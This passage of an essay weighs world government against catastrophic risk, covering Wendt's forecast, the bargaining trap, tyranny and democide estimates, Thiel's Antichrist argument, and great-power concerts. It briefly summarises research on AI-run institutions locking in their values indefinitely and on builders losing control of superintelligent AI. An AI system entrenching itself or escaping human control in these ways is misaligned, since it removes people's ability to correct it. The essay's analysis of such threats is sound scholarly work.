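| Society of states | One another's sovereignty, though they still fight limited wars | Wars become more costly, and citizens object to dying in them |
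| World society | Peaceful settlement of all disputes | If a state turns aggressive, nobody has a duty to help its victim |
| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | A member can leave and rearm, and nobody can hold it to its promises |
| World state | A common authority over organised force | Wendt expects it to last |

The stages are problems the world has to solve, and it may skip some or slip back. Wendt says that if Germany and its allies had won the Second World War, either the conquered peoples would have broken away or the victors would have had to accept them as equals. He thinks both paths lead eventually to a freely accepted world state.

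To explain the move to collective security, he imagines two countries, A and B, that have stopped fearing each other. A third country, C, then threatens B. If C conquers B, A will have an enemy on a border it no longer needed to guard. A therefore has a reason to defend B, and the two may form a permanent alliance.

The last step is the hardest, because great powers would give up the most. Wendt expects weaker states and groups to acquire more destructive weapons, and smaller states to unite into new great powers, until the existing great powers find it safer to accept a common law. In 2003 he gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples of such threats. The record since then doesn't support this step. A great power that feels threatened by the weak can try to become stronger instead of accepting a common law. The United States answered North Korea's bomb with sanctions, missile defences and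 a few summits, and al-Qaeda with wars and surveillance, but it gave no world body control of its forces.

Wendt tentatively guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, but he says his argument does not depend on the date.

He also has to show that a world state would last. He argues that a despotic one would fall because it denied its subjects recognition, and that nations would have less reason to leave one that respected them. A world state would have no foreigners to define itself against, but he thinks it could define itself against the anarchy that came before it, as modern Germany does against the Nazi state.

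These arguments make a lasting world state plausible, but they don't show that it is inevitable. If a world state had a 0.5 per cent chance of forming in any year without one, and a 0.25 per cent chance of breaking up in any year with one, it would almost certainly form eventually and almost certainly break up later. In the long run, the world would spend about a third of its time without one. Wendt's claim that a lasting world state is inevitable requires the chance of a break-up to be close to zero.

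### Does inevitability remove choice?

Wendt was a founder of constructivism, the school that explains world politics largely by the ideas states hold about themselves and one another. Constructivists usually conclude that people can change world politics by changing their ideas. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, accused Wendt of abandoning this view. Shannon argues that a world state is possible but that history can move backward as well as forward, and that talk of inevitability draws attention away from the conditions that might bring a world state about.

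Wendt had already argued in 2003 that people choose how they get to a world state and how fast, and are responsible for how well they live along the way. In his reply, published with Shannon's criticism, he adds that thinking about a future world state makes people aware of how their daily actions contribute to it. He says it also gives them hope and encourages the belief that whole societies can decide their own fate.

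This answers the charge that Wendt's theory leaves people nothing to choose, but not Shannon's point that nothing guarantees a world state. For a dangerous technology, how and when a world state forms also matter more than whether one eventually does, and Wendt leaves both open.

Wendt later gave moral argument a larger role. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he argues that liberal democracies contradict their own principles when they deny foreigners rights their citizens have, such as freedom of movement and protection from arbitrary killing. He thinks this contradiction will push states towards a common authority once democracy has spread everywhere. But the forecast now depends on the spread of democracy, which Shannon could fairly call a condition.

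### The trend towards larger units

A simpler argument extrapolates from history. Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200. Bostrom describes the same trend, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation-states and regional alliances. He thinks the trend points to a singleton, and that surveillance and artificial intelligence could speed it up while cryptography could slow it down. His forecast is safer than Wendt's because he calls a singleton probable rather than inevitable, and because a singleton could be a dominant power or a machine as well as a world state.

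Carneiro's figures give little support to Wendt's timing. A fall from 600,000 to 200 in 3,000 years means the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, the world would need almost 2,000 more years to reach one state.

The number of independent states has risen since 1945. The United Nations had 51 members that year, 99 at the end of 1960 and 159 in 1990, and it has had 193 since 2011. A few of the later members, such as Sweden and Switzerland, were already independent in 1945, but most were former colonies or parts of states that broke up. Mergers have been rare. Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed Tanzania in 1964, and Germany and Yemen each reunited in 1990.

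Wendt counts the rise in the number of states in favour of his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not treat them as full subjects, and he argues that they had to win recognition before they could willingly join anything larger. He may be right, but if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support the theory, the number is no test of it. A better test is whether the new states later place their armed forces under a common authority, and so far hardly any have.

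Another weakness of the older part of the trend as evidence is that much of the fall came from conquest. Wendt himself says conquest produces empires that don't last, and nuclear weapons now make the strongest states very hard to conquer. The count also gives Tuvalu as much weight as China. For controlling a dangerous technology, the number of states able to defy everyone else matters more. By one rough measure, that number has grown, from one nuclear-armed state in 1945 to nine today.

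In his 2015 talk, Wendt also pointed to European integration and to the great powers increasingly seeking United Nations approval for their wars, as in the Gulf in 1991 and Libya in 2011. Since then, Britain has left the European Union, Russia has invaded Ukraine, and the United States has bombed Iran without Security Council approval. Wendt's theory allows for setbacks, but he doesn't say how many would refute it.

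### Community before government

Like Wendt, Niebuhr thought a world government would need a world community, but he did not expect one to develop in time. In an essay on plans for the postwar world, Niebuhr (1942) complained that idealists imagined a central pool of power without asking where that power would come from. He made his fullest argument in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), writing that people obey a government mainly out of habit, loyalty and a shared sense of justice, and that the police deal with the few who don't. Police power, in his view, could not unite a divided community. He thought trade, fear of war and a sense of duty to other people connected the nations, but much too weakly to support a government.

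In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Morgenthau accepted that permanent peace required a world state, but he saw no world society whose members would be more loyal to it than to their nations. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* recounts that by about 1960 Niebuhr too had concluded that a world state was logically necessary.

Niebuhr underrated what governments can do to create a community. An official survey in 1863 found that about a quarter of the French population spoke no French. Over the following decades, schools, railways and military service taught many of these people to think of themselves as French. But French kings had acquired much of the country by war or inheritance, without the inhabitants' consent. Niebuhr accepted that a tyrant could impose a government on people who shared little, so his argument works best against a world government founded by agreement. Russell's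 plan to coerce the Soviet Union would have avoided the need for agreement, but at the risk of war.

### The bargaining trap

A world government formed by agreement also faces a problem of trust. States would have a reason to obey it once it existed, because it could protect those that did, but to create it each state has to give up its weapons in the hope that the others will too. Rousseau noticed this difficulty in the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a federation of Europe, writing that the federation would last forever if it existed for a single day, but that only a revolution could establish it.

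*Stillborn Leviathan* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear weapons and world government, describes the problem as a contradiction. States would have to agree to create an authority that could compel them, but agreeing would take a level of trust that only such an authority could provide. Wendt finds the same difficulty in Hobbes and adds that even if everyone submitted, the soldiers and police would still have to trust one another, with nobody above them to make them behave.

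The bargaining trap is that states can form a world government only if they already trust each other so much that they would hardly need one.

The second half of the trap is less certain than it sounds, because governments change. A state may trust its rival's present leaders but not whoever will rule there in fifty years. Suppose trust has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each decade, and a world government takes one decade to set up. A treaty that depends on trust then has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a century, while a world government needs trust only for the first decade. States that trust each other now would therefore have a reason to bind their successors while they can.

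But they would also have to trust the new government for the rest of the century, and good relations would make creating it seem less urgent. Wendt says that once states reliably defend each other, whether they are legally obliged to do so is "moot". He takes this as a reason not to resist a world state, but it is equally a reason not to bother creating one.

### The federalists' replies

World federalists often cited the thirteen American states as evidence that quarrelling states can unite. The states disputed trade and borders, yet in 1787 they drafted a constitution that gave them a common government. Niebuhr replied that the phrase "a more perfect Union" in its preamble implies that a union already existed. The Americans had formed it while fighting Britain. Their case shows that friendly states can agree on a government, but a world government would have to include rivals.

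European integration is a better example for the federalists. France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years, yet in 1951, six years after the last one ended, they agreed with four neighbours to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. This grew into a union with its own courts and currency. But in 1954 the French parliament rejected a common European army, and the union still doesn't command its members' forces. Wendt accepts that integration has gone least far in defence. The bargaining trap helps explain why. France and Germany no longer expect to fight each other, so merging their armies would solve a problem they don't have. They also began to integrate under American protection and with a common Soviet enemy, and a world union would have neither.

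Other federalists relied on fear of the bomb. Niebuhr answered that no peoples had ever formed a community because they feared each other, though many had done so because they feared a common enemy. The union of England and Scotland in 1707 is a partial exception. English leaders feared that Scotland would choose its own monarch and side with France, and they threatened Scottish trade to get negotiations. But the two countries had shared a monarch for a century, England was much stronger, and many people in both saw France as a common enemy.

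Fear has led nuclear powers to make agreements, but these fell far short of a world government. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and the next year they set up a hotline and agreed to ban all but underground nuclear tests. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he suggests that another catastrophe could speed up the creation of a singleton. That is possible, but after both wars the great powers kept their own armies and the right to refuse the new organizations' decisions.

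### Why neither forecast settles the question

These three statements cannot all be true: civilisation cannot survive without a world state, no world state will form in time, and civilisation will survive. Morgenthau feared that the first two were true. Waltz would reject the first. Proving that no world state will form in time doesn't show that civilisation can survive without one.

Someone can therefore consistently believe that a world state is necessary but unattainable, though this is a grim position. It is less grim if "unattainable" means "unattainable for now", as it did for Morgenthau. He wanted diplomacy to reduce the danger of war while slowly creating the conditions for a world state. This makes sense if diplomacy can keep the risk low for long enough, but if it could do so indefinitely, a world state would not be necessary.

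Even if Wendt's forecast were correct, it wouldn't show that a world state is necessary, because one could arrive too late. At the steady risk of 1 per cent a year considered earlier, a nuclear war would be more likely than not before a world state that takes 100 years to form, and 87 per cent likely before one that takes 200. If laboratories learn to make an engineered pathogen within ten years, it would be a danger long before either date. And if civilisation does last until Wendt's world state forms, it will have survived another century or two without one.

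## The danger of a world tyranny

Even if people could build a world government in time, many would refuse it for fear that it would become a tyranny over the whole Earth. This objection combines four claims:

1. A world government would tend to become despotic.
2. Nobody outside it could defeat it, shelter its victims or show them a better way to live.
3. Governments have killed vast numbers of people under their control, so concentrated power may be as dangerous as war.
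4. New technology could make such a regime permanent.

### Would a world government become despotic?

Part of Kant's argument, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so a "soulless despotism" would crush the germs of goodness and then lapse into anarchy. The liberal philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire full of peoples fighting for their freedom. Niebuhr argued that a world government without a world community behind it would have to rule by authoritarian means.

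Kant was attacking a single power that had absorbed the others, and he still thought a world republic of free and equal citizens was the ideal. Size also seems a poor guide to tyranny. India has 1.4 billion people and has held competitive elections since the early 1950s, apart from an interruption in the 1970s, while Equatorial Guinea has fewer than two million and has had the same president since 1979. Distance mattered more when an order took months to arrive, so fast communication weakens Kant's argument, though it also helps a despot watch people far away.

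None of this shows that a world government would stay free. Elections might restrain it less than they restrain national governments, since one voter among billions has little reason to study what the government does. The legal scholar Ilya Somin raises this problem of voter ignorance in an essay for the Cato Institute.

### No rival and no refuge

Bostrom points out that several things limit the damage when a single state goes bad. Competitors may overtake it, other states may invade, some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and better-run societies may give reformers a model. For example, Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979, and about three million East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would face none of these checks, because no rival power would exist outside it.

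The economist Bryan Caplan thinks free rivals also weaken totalitarian regimes from within. In a preview of his work on the subject for Econlib (2005), he notes that such regimes have been short-lived. Hitler's fell in war after less than thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became much milder after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime therefore needs successors who still believe in it. But it must let its future leaders learn from the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their belief. A world government would not face this dilemma because there would be no outside world to learn from.

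Rivals make tyranny harder to sustain, but they don't guarantee that it will end. North Korea's regime has passed power from father to son twice and has outlasted the Soviet Union, even though South Korea, just across the border, is far richer and freer.

Somin's main objection to a world government is that people can't "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere. That is true of the world government's own policies, but a federation could guarantee free movement between its members. People could then escape a bad local government more easily than they can now, when most states turn most foreigners away.

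Deudney notes that some advocates of space settlement want colonies as "freedom insurance" against a world government. He expects the colonies to be small tyrannies themselves, which is plausible because whoever runs a colony's air supply controls everyone there.

### How many people governments have killed

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for killing by governments, apart from deaths in battle. His *20th Century Democide* puts the total for 1900 to 1999 at 262 million. He raised his earlier estimate of 174 million by adding 38 million for the famine under Mao and 50 million for deaths in European colonies. According to the political scientist Barbara Harff, his data show about six times as many civilians killed by governments as soldiers killed in war.

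Rummel's totals are high estimates. His figure for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is several times what many historians accept. Many of the victims in his totals were foreigners under occupation or colonial rule. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan uses a lower and narrower figure of more than 100 million civilian deaths under totalitarian governments. Even that figure supports Deudney's view that people need protection from their rulers as well as from their neighbours.

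The scale could be larger under a world state. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of roughly a fifth of Cambodians in less than four years. The same share of the world's population would be about 1.6 billion people, which is above Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. If Caplan is right, a totalitarian world government would not become gentle just because its power was secure. He argues that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to turn ordinary people into willing servants.

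Supporters of world government can reply that sovereign states did all this killing, often while other governments treated it as an internal matter. The philosopher Charles Jones makes a similar point about violations of rights. Rummel also found that democracies committed far less mass killing, so the kind of government seems to matter more than the number of governments. Both replies are fair, but they depend on the world government staying democratic.

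### A regime that never ends

Caplan's chapter puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years, and then last at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. But to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about 0.07 per cent, and the Soviet Union lasted only 69 years. Caplan repeated the 5 per cent estimate in a post for Econlib (2008), where he called it guesswork and said he had never lost sleep over it.

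Caplan thinks technology matters mainly because it could solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises the conditions he had in mind, which include better surveillance, control over behaviour and longer lives for leaders. Bostrom similarly thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton "perpetually stable".

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work that people do. It concludes that an institution run by such AI could pursue its original aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. Human institutions drift because their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules. An institution run by AI could store its founding values as digital data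 and use error correction to copy them exactly. It could also keep copies of its original AI systems and consult them about new cases. If later systems began to drift, it could replace them with earlier versions. Storing copies in many places would protect it from local disasters, and AI police and soldiers would remove the need for loyal human ones.

This assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The same methods could preserve a liberal constitution and the procedures for amending it. But a mistake in the founding values would last as long as the institution did, so permanence is dangerous even when the founders mean well.

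Refusing to form a world government wouldn't rule out lock-in. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. Governments now need the cooperation of workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company or state whose machines did the work, generated the revenue and did the fighting would need much less cooperation, and might come to dominate the world without anyone having agreed to a world government.

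### Thiel's warning

Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, raises the tyranny objection against people who warn about catastrophe. He puts it in terms of the Antichrist, in Christian tradition a deceiver who gains power shortly before the end of the world. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist as someone who seeks to dominate the world through a single state, and named Nero and perhaps Napoleon as forerunners. He developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them surprisingly libertarian.

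Thiel argues that a would-be world ruler no longer has to conquer anyone. The ruler only has to talk about Armageddon "nonstop" until frightened people hand over the power to prevent it. People already fear AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and Thiel calls one-world governance the "default political solution" to all such dangers. Both quotations come from his interview with the New York Times. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures* (2025) includes the first, and *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, by Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, includes the second. Thiel also worries, in a passage that Arc quotes, that fear of a third world war pushes people towards "peace at any price".

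In the lectures, he called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to The Week's *Religion*. He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among them.

Caplan made a secular version of the argument in 2008, when he warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government. His warning was about exaggerated worries. If the danger is real, people are not wrong to want protection, even though a tyrant may still exploit it. The possibility that someone could misuse a warning about the danger is not evidence that the warning is false.

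Fear has helped dictators within states. The day after the Reichstag burned in February 1933, Hitler's government used the fear of a communist uprising to suspend civil liberties throughout Germany. But Hitler was already chancellor, and his party controlled the Prussian police. Nobody holds a comparable office over the world, and the great fear of the late 1940s did not create one. Thiel's mechanism seems more likely to work once a global body with inspectors and emergency powers exists, so it is a better reason to limit such a body than to keep quiet about the dangers.

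Bostrom's papers already contain much of his answer to Thiel. They described the danger of a bad singleton long before Thiel's lectures, and they reach no verdict on whether stronger global governance would be worth its risks. Yudkowsky answers differently. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares ask existing states to ban superintelligent AI by treaty, rather than to form a world state. They argue that whoever built such an AI would lose control of it and everyone would die, so no human would win a race to build it. If Bostrom is right that a decisive lead in AI could instead let one group form a singleton, holding the technology back would also help prevent a one-world state. Thiel could reply that a treaty strong enough to work would grow into a world government, as Morgenthau's view of disarmament implies.

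Thiel published the argument again in 2026, this time with the Antichrist as a benevolent technocrat who speaks of safety and global coordination. Fortune (2026) objected that this describes exactly the people who want to regulate Thiel. Critics have also pointed out that Palantir builds the kind of surveillance technology a world tyrant would want. Thiel's interests are a reason to examine his argument closely, but they don't refute it. The larger weakness is that his description fits an honest regulator as well as a future despot. Telling them apart requires knowing what powers the regulator would hold and who could remove the regulator from office.

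The New Republic's *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* says that Thiel looks for a "narrow path" between Armageddon and Antichrist but offers no solutions. At Oxford in 2023, he suggested that people should perhaps fear the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon. Whether they should depends on how likely each is, how bad it would be, and how much safeguards could help.

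### Safeguards and what they cost

Early advocates of a world state knew it might become a despotism. Deudney recounts that they proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. The basic problem was that any force able to disarm a great power could also subdue one.

A federal division of powers is the usual first answer to the danger of world tyranny. The philosopher Thomas Pogge would give central organs the final say in some fields and leave it to states in others. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan describes states in such an order as one level of appeal among several, so a person mistreated at one level could turn to another. This works only if each level can resist the others. Germany was a federation in 1932, and its largest state, Prussia, had a strong police force of its own. The national government removed Prussia's elected leaders by decree that July, and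 the police did not fight. Where the division holds, it weakens enforcement, because member governments can use their power to block oppressive orders to block lawful inspections too.

A narrow remit limits what the authority may do. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* concedes that an omnipotent world state holding all the weapons of mass destruction would be too likely to become a tyranny, but argues that this is no objection to a limited world government. A body that may only run uranium plants has no legal power over newspapers or churches, so everyone would notice if it began to censor them. This partly answers the political theorist Michael Walzer, who fears that a world state would leave no room for religions that need to live apart. But a body confined to uranium could do nothing about a new pathogen, and if anyone could make the pathogen at home, a remit wide enough to stop them would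 include mass surveillance.

Deudney also wants intergovernmental bodies to have no more than a residual capacity for violence. Their officials could then hardly stage a coup against the world. But they also couldn't stop a great power that defied them, so his union relies on its other members to respond.

If countries could leave a world government, it would have rivals again and people would have somewhere to flee. The American economist James Yunker has proposed a federation whose members could leave at any time and keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons. That removes most of the danger of tyranny, but also most of the protection against nuclear war. A state that wanted a forbidden weapon could leave before building it. How much this matters depends on the technology. If leaving takes a year's notice and the weapon takes two more years to build, the other members have three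 years to respond. If a state can prepare legally and finish the weapon within days of leaving, the right to leave gives it a practical way around the ban. A federation could let members leave its parliament and stop paying its taxes but still hold them to the ban, though it would then be enforcing a law on countries that had no vote on it.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. Regions with their own laws, schools and press could give one another the examples and refuge that foreign countries provide now. Some republicans argue that only a global state would be strong enough to protect local cultures from global capitalism. But a bad singleton could abolish this variety, unless the regions had enough money and police of their own to resist. The regions also could not differ on whether to allow the dangerous technology, since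 one region that allowed it could endanger all the others.

### Weighing tyranny against catastrophe

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year in the present order, 0.1 per cent under a world government, and 0.2 per cent under a weaker order with some of the safeguards above. Suppose also that the world government has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny and the weaker order a 5 per cent chance. With the loss from catastrophe set at 100, the table gives the total expected loss over a century for three views of how bad the tyranny would be.

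| Order | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Expected loss if tyranny counts as 10 | If it counts as 50 | If it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present order | 39.4% | 0% | 39.4 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Weaker order | 18.1% | 5% | 18.6 | 20.6 | 23.1 |
| World government | 9.5% | 50% | 14.5 | 34.5 | 59.5 |

Compared with the present order, the world government lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 30 percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by 50. It is therefore better only if tyranny is less than about 0.6 times as bad as catastrophe. If the chance of tyranny under world government is 25 per cent, as Caplan estimates, rather than 50, this limit rises to about 1.2. The limit also rises if the present order could itself end in tyranny, as Einstein feared. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, and the chance under world government is again 50 per cent, the limit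 is about 0.75.

The weaker order changes the comparison much more, because it achieves about 70 per cent of the risk reduction that a world government would. Moving from the weaker order to a world government lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 9 further percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by 45, so it is worthwhile only if tyranny is less than about a fifth as bad as catastrophe.

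How bad a tyranny would be depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a catastrophe killed 15 per cent of humanity, the survivors might rebuild within a century, so a cruel regime that lasted a million years would be far worse. Many people would still prefer the tyranny to extinction, since life under it might be worth living and it might one day end. Someone who fears engineered plagues that kill everyone can therefore reasonably accept a risk of tyranny that would be reckless to take just to prevent a limited nuclear war.

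The weaker order's advantage also depends on how long it lasts. If it collapsed after fifty years and the yearly risk returned to 0.5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe over the century would be about 30 per cent instead of 18 per cent. World government would then be better if tyranny were less than about 0.45 times as bad as catastrophe.

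## Concerts of great powers

A concert of great powers is one form such a weaker order could take. Its members settle major questions jointly, with no ruler above them who could become a world tyrant. The best-known example, the Concert of Europe, kept its members from fighting one another for almost forty years after 1815.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending U.S. Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) describes the concert model as seeking comity and joint action among the major powers. A concert includes the states most likely to fight each other, unlike an alliance, whose members promise to help each other against outsiders. It also requires its members to agree, whereas in a balance of power each state arms or looks for partners to match its strongest rival. A concert cannot bind a member that objects, as a world government could.

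### How the Concert of Europe worked

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to keep meeting in peacetime, and they admitted France in 1818. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) finds four basic rules in their treaties. The great powers claimed a special right to decide Europe's affairs. None of them could change borders without at least consulting the others. They would meet when disputes arose, which they did 26 times by the usual count. They favoured conservative monarchies over revolutionary governments, though Britain never fully accepted this rule.

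The Concert had no permanent staff and almost no written procedures. Its members often threatened each other at meetings but rarely carried out the threats, and they took care not to humiliate one another. Russia passed up several chances to take territory from the weakening Ottoman Empire. Small states were also safer than before. Lascurettes writes that no European state disappeared between 1815 and 1859, although Austria annexed the tiny Free City of Cracow in 1846, over British and French protests.

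Members of the Concert first split over revolutions in Spain and Naples in 1820. Austria, Prussia and Russia declared at Troppau that they could use force to restore a government if a revolution threatened other states. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, replied that this might be justified in a particular case but could not be a general rule. He still let Austria invade Naples in 1821, on condition that it took no territory. When France invaded Spain in 1823, Britain again objected and stayed out. The Concert survived because members could opt out of a joint action without trying to stop it. The same arrangement would not work for a ban on a dangerous technology, since a great power that opted out could build the technology.

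Belgium was a harder case because the powers wanted different outcomes. In 1830 the Belgians rebelled against the Dutch king, whose enlarged kingdom the powers had created as a barrier against France. The tsar wanted to send troops to help the king, but he soon needed his army to put down a revolt in Poland. A conference in London recognised Belgium's independence and declared it neutral. The Belgians then offered their throne to a son of the French king, but the French king refused it on his son's behalf after Britain objected. In August 1831 a French army drove out an invading Dutch army. The British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, warned that France would face a general war if its troops stayed, and they left within weeks.

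The Concert came closest to arms control in Egypt. Its governor, Mehemet Ali, had taken Syria from his Ottoman overlord and built a large modern army. In 1840 four of the powers forced him to withdraw, and the settlement limited his army to 18,000 men. France, which had backed him, talked of war for a few months and then gave way. No member of the Concert accepted a similar limit on its own army.

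### Why it held until the Crimean War

The historian Paul Schroeder thought the Concert worked because statesmen had changed their ideas. In *The Transformation of European Politics* (1994), he argued that they came to blame balance-of-power competition itself for the ruinous wars and therefore adopted new rules. Lascurettes reports that Schroeder was struck that they repeatedly settled the kinds of disputes that eighteenth-century diplomats never managed to.

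In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that concerts arise after a great war against a state that tried to dominate the rest. Such a war makes another one look too destructive, and the winners are used to working together. Frequent meetings also help each state see what the others are doing, so a state that cooperates is less likely to be exploited. Jervis expected these effects to fade as memories of the war faded.

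Sceptics such as Korina Kagan doubt that the Concert's rules changed what states did. Branislav Slantchev argued in 2005 that the way the peace settlement divided territory gave enough powers an interest in defending it. Lascurettes finds the sceptics unconvincing, because leaders talked and behaved so differently from their predecessors.

The episodes do not settle the dispute. France left Belgium as the Concert's rules required, but it would also have faced a war against several powers if it had stayed. None of these explanations is very encouraging for a ban on a decisive weapon. If interests held the Concert together, it worked only as long as no member saw a chance to gain much by breaking the rules, and such a weapon would offer that chance. If ideas held it together, the statesmen had learned them from more than twenty years of war.

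The revolutions of 1848 drove out Metternich, the Austrian minister who had helped design the Concert, and brought in leaders who worried more about opinion at home. In 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces. Diplomats in Vienna drafted a compromise that Russia accepted, but the Ottomans insisted on changes, and by the following spring Britain and France were at war with Russia. When a great power refused to give way, the other members could only fight or let the matter go, the same choice they would have had without the Concert.

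### A concert written into law

Franklin Roosevelt drew on the Concert when he planned the United Nations Security Council. Unlike the Concert, the Council has legal power under the UN Charter to give orders to every member state. Such an order needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

The veto lets the five permanent members act together against any other state and protects each of them from the other four. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council made Iraq accept inspectors, who uncovered and dismantled a secret nuclear weapons programme. In February 2022, eleven members voted to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed the resolution. Changing the Charter also requires the consent of all five, so any one of them can block the abolition of the veto. In 1946, Baruch asked Moscow to give up this veto protection on atomic energy.

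A permanent member can also shield a smaller state. The Council unanimously imposed a series of sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. In 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, ended the mandate of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions. So a concert can keep a technology from weaker states only while none of its members would rather have one of those states as a partner.

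Lascurettes thinks a formal veto makes a concert worse. At the Congress of Vienna, Prussia wanted the whole of Saxony. Britain, Austria and France secretly agreed to fight if necessary, and Prussia settled for about two-fifths. He argues that Prussia could have deadlocked the congress if it had held a legal veto. But a veto in the UN Security Council only denies the other powers the Council's authority. They can still put pressure on an offender outside it, as many did with sanctions on Russia after 2022. Without the veto, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably not have joined the UN.

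### Proposals for a new concert

*The New Concert of Powers* (Haass and Kupchan, 2021) proposed a concert of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together have about 70 per cent of the world's output and military spending. Each would keep a senior diplomat at a permanent headquarters, perhaps in Geneva or Singapore. Four regional organisations, including the African Union, would have delegations there. The members would talk in private and seek consensus, with no votes, vetoes or binding commitments, and would leave the UN and other bodies to carry out what they agreed. The agenda would include the spread of weapons of mass destruction and rules for artificial intelligence.

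Each member could still act alone when it judged its vital interests to be at stake. The others would then coordinate their response and expel any member that became a habitual aggressor. The right to act alone would be a serious weakness in controlling a dangerous technology, because a government tempted by a decisive weapon would claim that its vital interests were at stake.

Stewart Patrick, who worked for Haass at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the proposal seductive but "ultimately unpersuasive". Aspenia Online's *The elusive Concert of Powers* doubts that China would rule out using force over Taiwan, which Beijing regards as an internal matter. The article also expects countries such as Brazil, Nigeria and Turkey to resent their place in the hierarchy, as Canada and Australia did when Roosevelt planned the Security Council. Haass and Kupchan accept that their concert would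 reinforce inequality among states, but they think every alternative is either ineffective or unattainable.

Their plan also assumes that no member is intent on conquest. In 2021 they judged that neither Russia nor China had become such a state, but Russia invaded Ukraine eleven months later. The European Union would presumably have wanted to expel Russia from a concert, while China and India, which kept buying Russian oil, would probably have refused. Yang (2026) argues in *A Trump–Xi–Putin Summit Could Remake the World Order* that the three strongest powers, including the United States, all now want to revise the existing order.

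The idea has returned in a narrower form. Defense One (2025) reported in December that an unpublished draft of the American national security strategy proposed a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan, which would hold regular summits. ThePrint's *G7 out, C5 in* reports that a US government spokesman said no such version existed.

On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), as published by Xinhua, reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Anatol Lieven (2026), writing for Responsible Statecraft, called the meeting a first cautious step towards a concert. Fried, a former American diplomat, thought it produced very little (*A tale of two meetings*, 2026).

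The details support Fried's view. The three leaders promised to work against the spread of nuclear weapons to others but announced no talks on limiting their own. China has always rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Reuters 2026). Trump's earlier approaches to Xi and Putin had also won little cooperation. The political scientist Daniel Drezner points out that China refused to help with sanctions on Iran during the American war there, and that Russia gave Iran intelligence and drone parts (*So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?*, 2026).

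### A suspect inside the concert

Suppose three great powers, A, B and C, agree to ban work on a dangerous type of pathogen and together make every smaller state comply. Then A's spies see signs of a secret programme in C.

A cannot be sure what the signs mean. Suppose the chance that C was cheating was 10 per cent before the signs appeared, and that such signs appear in 80 per cent of cases when a state is cheating and 20 per cent when it isn't. The chance that C is cheating is then about 31 per cent. A asks C about the signs in private and requests a visit to the laboratory. If an innocent C would agree 70 per cent of the time and a guilty one 10 per cent, a refusal raises the chance to about 57 per cent. That is alarming, but an innocent state with other military secrets might also refuse.

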